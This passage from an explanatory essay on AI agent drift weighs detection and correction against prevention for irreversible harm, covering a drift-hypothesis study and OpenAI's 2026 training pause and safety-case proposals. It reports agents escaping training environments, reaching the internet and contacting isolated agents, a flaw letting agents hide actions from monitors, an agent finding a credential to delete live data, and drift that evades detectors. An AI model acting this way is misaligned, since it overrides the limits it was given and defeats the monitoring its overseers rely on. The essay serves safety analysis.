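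The company can't learn the 1-in-50 figure from experience. At these rates, the permanent loss happens about once in 5,000 months, or 417 years, with one agent. A company with 100 such agents would still expect to wait more than four years for the first loss, so a few years without one provide almost no evidence about whether the estimate is right.

The company may also bear only part of the loss. If it has assets of $100 million, it can't lose more than that, and its expected cost from the disaster is $20,000 a month instead of $400,000. The agent then looks profitable to the company, at $160,000 a month, while other people bear an expected loss of $380,000 a month. Similarly, the connected institutions in Nagaraj and Lee's model invest too little in prevention because part of the benefit goes to others.

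### Whether detection and repair can meet a limit on irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under certain assumptions, detection and repair cannot reduce irreversible harm below a strict lower limit. In their model, the operator has three kinds of control. Review catches harmful actions, reversal undoes them, and prevention makes some irreversible actions impossible for the agent. The limit applies to the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1% of sessions.

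The central assumption is that only prevention affects irreversible losses. If such losses occur in a share *p* of sessions and each is at least *θ*, the average loss in the worst share *t* of sessions is at least:

> *θ* × *p* / *t*, as long as *p* is smaller than *t*

In one example, irreversible losses of at least $50,000 occurred in about 0.59% of sessions. Those sessions made up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss across the worst 1% was at least about $29,500. In the simulation, that average was about $148,000 because many losses were larger than the minimum. The limit on the average was $2,500, so even perfect review and reversal of all other losses would not have met it. The cheapest combination of measures that met the limit made about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible.

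The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the assumption. Anthropic's internal monitor, for instance, checks actions before its agents carry them out, so it can stop some irreversible ones. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks such actions with probability *q*, the minimum falls by the same proportion. With *q* at 50%, the average of $148,000 falls to $74,000. Review would have to block more than 98% of irreversible losses to meet the $2,500 limit without prevention. That accuracy would be hard to reach, especially if a reviewer shares the agent's blind spots, but it isn't impossible.

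The paper also covers an agent that runs continuously. If irreversible events happen at a steady rate *Λ*, the chance of at least one in a period *T* is 1 − e^(−*ΛT*), whatever the operator monitors. The paper's explanation is that the event is instantaneous, so a monitor that first detects it when it happens is always too late to prevent it.

This is a good argument about an event that comes without warning, but a drifting agent may give other signs first. Suppose a drifted agent has a 0.1% chance each day of causing an irreversible loss. If staff notice smaller errors and stop it after 5 days, the chance of such a loss is about 0.5%, compared with about 2.3% if they take 23 days. Nagaraj and Lee exclude this possibility by assuming that no intervention changes the rate or the agent's condition. They also say that monitoring can be decisive for reversible harm.

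The paper is unclear about whether approval before an action takes effect counts as prevention. One passage counts a confirmation step or a settlement delay as prevention because it changes which actions the agent can complete by itself. Another lists review that waits for human confirmation among the interventions an operator makes while the agent is running, which the paper claims can't help. If approval counts as prevention, part of the claim that only prevention works is true by definition.

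The theorem still supports the rule that an action nobody can undo needs a control that works before the action takes effect. Reading the logs the next morning is too late, but a reversibility gate can work if the people or programs that approve actions catch enough of the bad ones.

### Whether correction selects for hidden drift

So far, correction has worked whenever it came in time. In an Alignment Forum post, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider whether repeated correction could make drift harder to find. Their *Alignment Drift Hypothesis* is that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers use fixed, unreliable tests to select for alignment.

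They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that has a long-term memory. As such an agent's memories grow, its values shift. Developers correct the agents whose drift trips a lie detector, but those whose drift goes unnoticed carry on, so a growing share of the remaining drift is the kind that the detectors miss.

Whether correction after detection is enough depends on whether the detectors keep missing the same agents. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, ten drift each month, and a monthly check finds 90% of those that have drifted. If the misses are random, the next check will probably catch an agent that the last one missed, and only about one drifted agent remains after each check. If instead one in ten drifts in a way the check can never find, undetected agents accumulate at about one a month, reaching nearly 60 after five years.

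Real detectors seem to fall in between. In Dubey's tests, the AI judge systematically missed one kind of failure that a different monitor caught, so a developer who adds or changes tests can find some of the hidden cases.

The argument also works only if modifications push agents towards misalignment more often than away from it. Clymer and colleagues compare an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room, because both are in very specific states, which random changes tend to destroy. But they also raise a strong objection. Misalignment that evades every detector is a very specific state too, so random changes should also destroy it. The hypothesis could still hold if there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, but as far as they knew, nobody had tested this.

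In a simulation of 10,000 agents that differed in how readily they drifted and how easily their drift could be detected, agents that drifted quickly got caught, so the survivors drifted more and more slowly. The share of aligned agents fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of checks, so it dropped about as much between 10 and 100 checks as between 100 and 1,000. When fewer agents in the starting population were slow to drift, much more misalignment built up before the rate levelled off.

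In another toy model, developers trained a system directly against a detector. Each correction made the system more aligned but the detector slightly less reliable, so the system looked more aligned than it was. Alignment fell to zero unless distorting the detector carried a penalty, as it might if the detector relied on something the system needed for its work.

The evidence from real models is weak. In a small experiment by Clymer and colleagues, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters drifted very little, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. They also note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developer didn't train to be honest or harmless, mostly reasoned in benign ways. They guess that the hypothesis is false or not a problem in practice, but they consider it plausible for more capable systems.

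Retraining an agent until a detector stops flagging it could teach the agent to avoid the detector. Restoring an approved copy avoids this risk because it involves no further training. Developers can also keep some detectors out of training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that the automated graders that score a model during training should not see its step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions from monitors that read that reasoning.

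### The case for relying on correction

An operator can choose a form of learning that is easy to correct. If an agent can't change its weights and learns only by adding up to 20 written notes a week, a person needs less than an hour to read everything it has learned. Notes can still interact in ways a reader misses, as in the impatience tests, but the operator can also test the agent with new notes on old requests before putting those notes into use.

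Regular resets are even simpler, because nobody has to detect anything. If the retailer restores the February notes every week, drift through notes is never more than a week old. If the harmful share of an agent's actions grows steadily with time, splitting a period into ten equal parts, with a reset after each, divides the total harm by ten. Resets also remove the hidden cases that the selection argument relies on. They have the same limits as any return to an earlier version, though somebody can review what the agent has learned and restore the useful parts.

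Small early failures can protect against large ones. If one in 1,000 harmful actions is a disaster, as in the earlier example, stopping the agent after four harmful actions instead of 29 cuts the chance of a disaster from about 3% to 0.4%. In the decision above, the 1-in-50 chance of a permanent loss could fall far enough to make the agent worth using. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that tests might keep improving faster than new kinds of drift appear.

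I find this case persuasive for agents like the refund agent, whose errors are small and frequent, but much weaker when dangerous opportunities are rare. An agent might handle thousands of bookings without a single warning sign and then find a credential that lets it delete a database. Small failures also give no warning if the agent hides them, or if its values have changed only in situations it seldom meets.

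Prevention also has drawbacks. A company that doesn't use the agent gives up $200,000 a month, and the people who do the work instead also make mistakes. An agent that can't update its notes will keep repeating errors its users have already corrected. If only the careful companies hold back, customers may move to less careful competitors, and the total risk may not fall.

### The value of waiting

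The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) studied this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the example of whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it would be worth undeveloped. If development is irreversible and better information will arrive later, developing now has an extra disadvantage, because it removes the chance to act on that information. This holds even for someone who cares only about the average result and not about risk.

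Suppose the company thinks there is a 60% chance that its agent can never cause the $2 billion loss, in which case it gains $180,000 a month, and a 40% chance that the 1-in-50 figure is right, in which case it loses $220,000 a month. A three-month test would show which is true. The company could also dismiss the staff who now do the work, which would commit it to the agent for two years.

| Choice | Expected result over 24 months |
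|---|---|
| Start now and dismiss the staff | $480,000 |
| Start now, keep the staff and stop if the test goes badly | $2,328,000 |
| Wait for the test, then decide | $2,268,000 |

Starting now is slightly better than waiting if the company can stop later, but waiting is worth almost $1.8 million more if it can't. Most of the value comes from being able to go back to the old process, so an operator that wants to use an agent early should keep that process running for a while.

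Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. If the test revealed nothing, three months of delay would cost the company $60,000 and leave it with the same decision. Watching the agent for three months would reveal almost nothing about a loss that happens once in 417 years. A better test would check whether the agent can take the dangerous action at all, for example by searching its environment for credentials it shouldn't have.

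### What prevention involves

The most precise form of prevention is to withhold a permission. Nagaraj and Lee give the examples of a coding agent with read-only access to files and a customer-service agent that can't make payments. In the decision above, suppose the company could block the one action that might cause the $2 billion loss by giving up a quarter of the agent's value. It would then gain $130,000 a month ($150,000 in value minus $20,000 in recoverable losses), which is better than either full use or none.

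One argument for removing a dangerous ability instead of monitoring its use is that removal stays effective as agents and attackers become more capable, whereas a monitor has to keep up with them. In practice, people may wrongly believe they have removed an ability. PocketOS's agent, for example, was not supposed to have a credential that could delete live data, but it found one.

Freezing updates prevents drift rather than limiting what a drifted agent can do. The operator keeps the weights fixed and stops the agent from writing notes that it will read later. The agent's behavior can still change during a long task, so the operator also has to limit how long it runs before a restart. Freezing does not fix faults that the agent had from the start.

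Not deploying the agent, or stopping or pausing its training, prevents the most harm but also gives up the most value.

### The training pauses and safety cases of 2026

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after the September breach. The model had gained only limited internet access, and staff were investigating within 18 minutes, so the pause wasn't a response to slow detection. OpenAI used the time to change what its models could access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

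During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the training environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be separated from. OpenAI fixed them. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

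In October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Keeping the exposure interval short therefore depends on how reliable the monitors are.

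While the pause was still in force, OpenAI also called for written safety arguments before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. Ideally, these arguments would be *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those already used in other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power.

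Under the proposed guidelines, described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. This would limit the response time even when staff are asleep or unsure. Developers would also track where they had used a misaligned model's output, for instance to train or grade other models, so that they could remove its influence.

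The guidelines cover training and leave out deployment, where drift as defined here takes place. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that the company's research settings differ from those its customers use, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training. A safety case for a deployed agent that keeps learning would also need to compare a measured exposure interval, ideally from drills with planted drift, to the correction window for each serious kind of harm.

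OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a wider set of rules. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. OpenAI acknowledges that this slows its releases, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's values, and more on the model's alignment once the model has wider access. This makes sense if a model stays the same after its review, but drift would weaken its alignment, which is the protection OpenAI relies on most at that stage.

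On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before building a system beyond each limit. The first limit would depend on whether the developer can reliably monitor the model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One reason OpenAI gave for common rules was that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, since a company that pauses alone can lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of new frontier models, in its case by six weeks, and says no safety incident prompted the delay.

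The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards them by combining *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.
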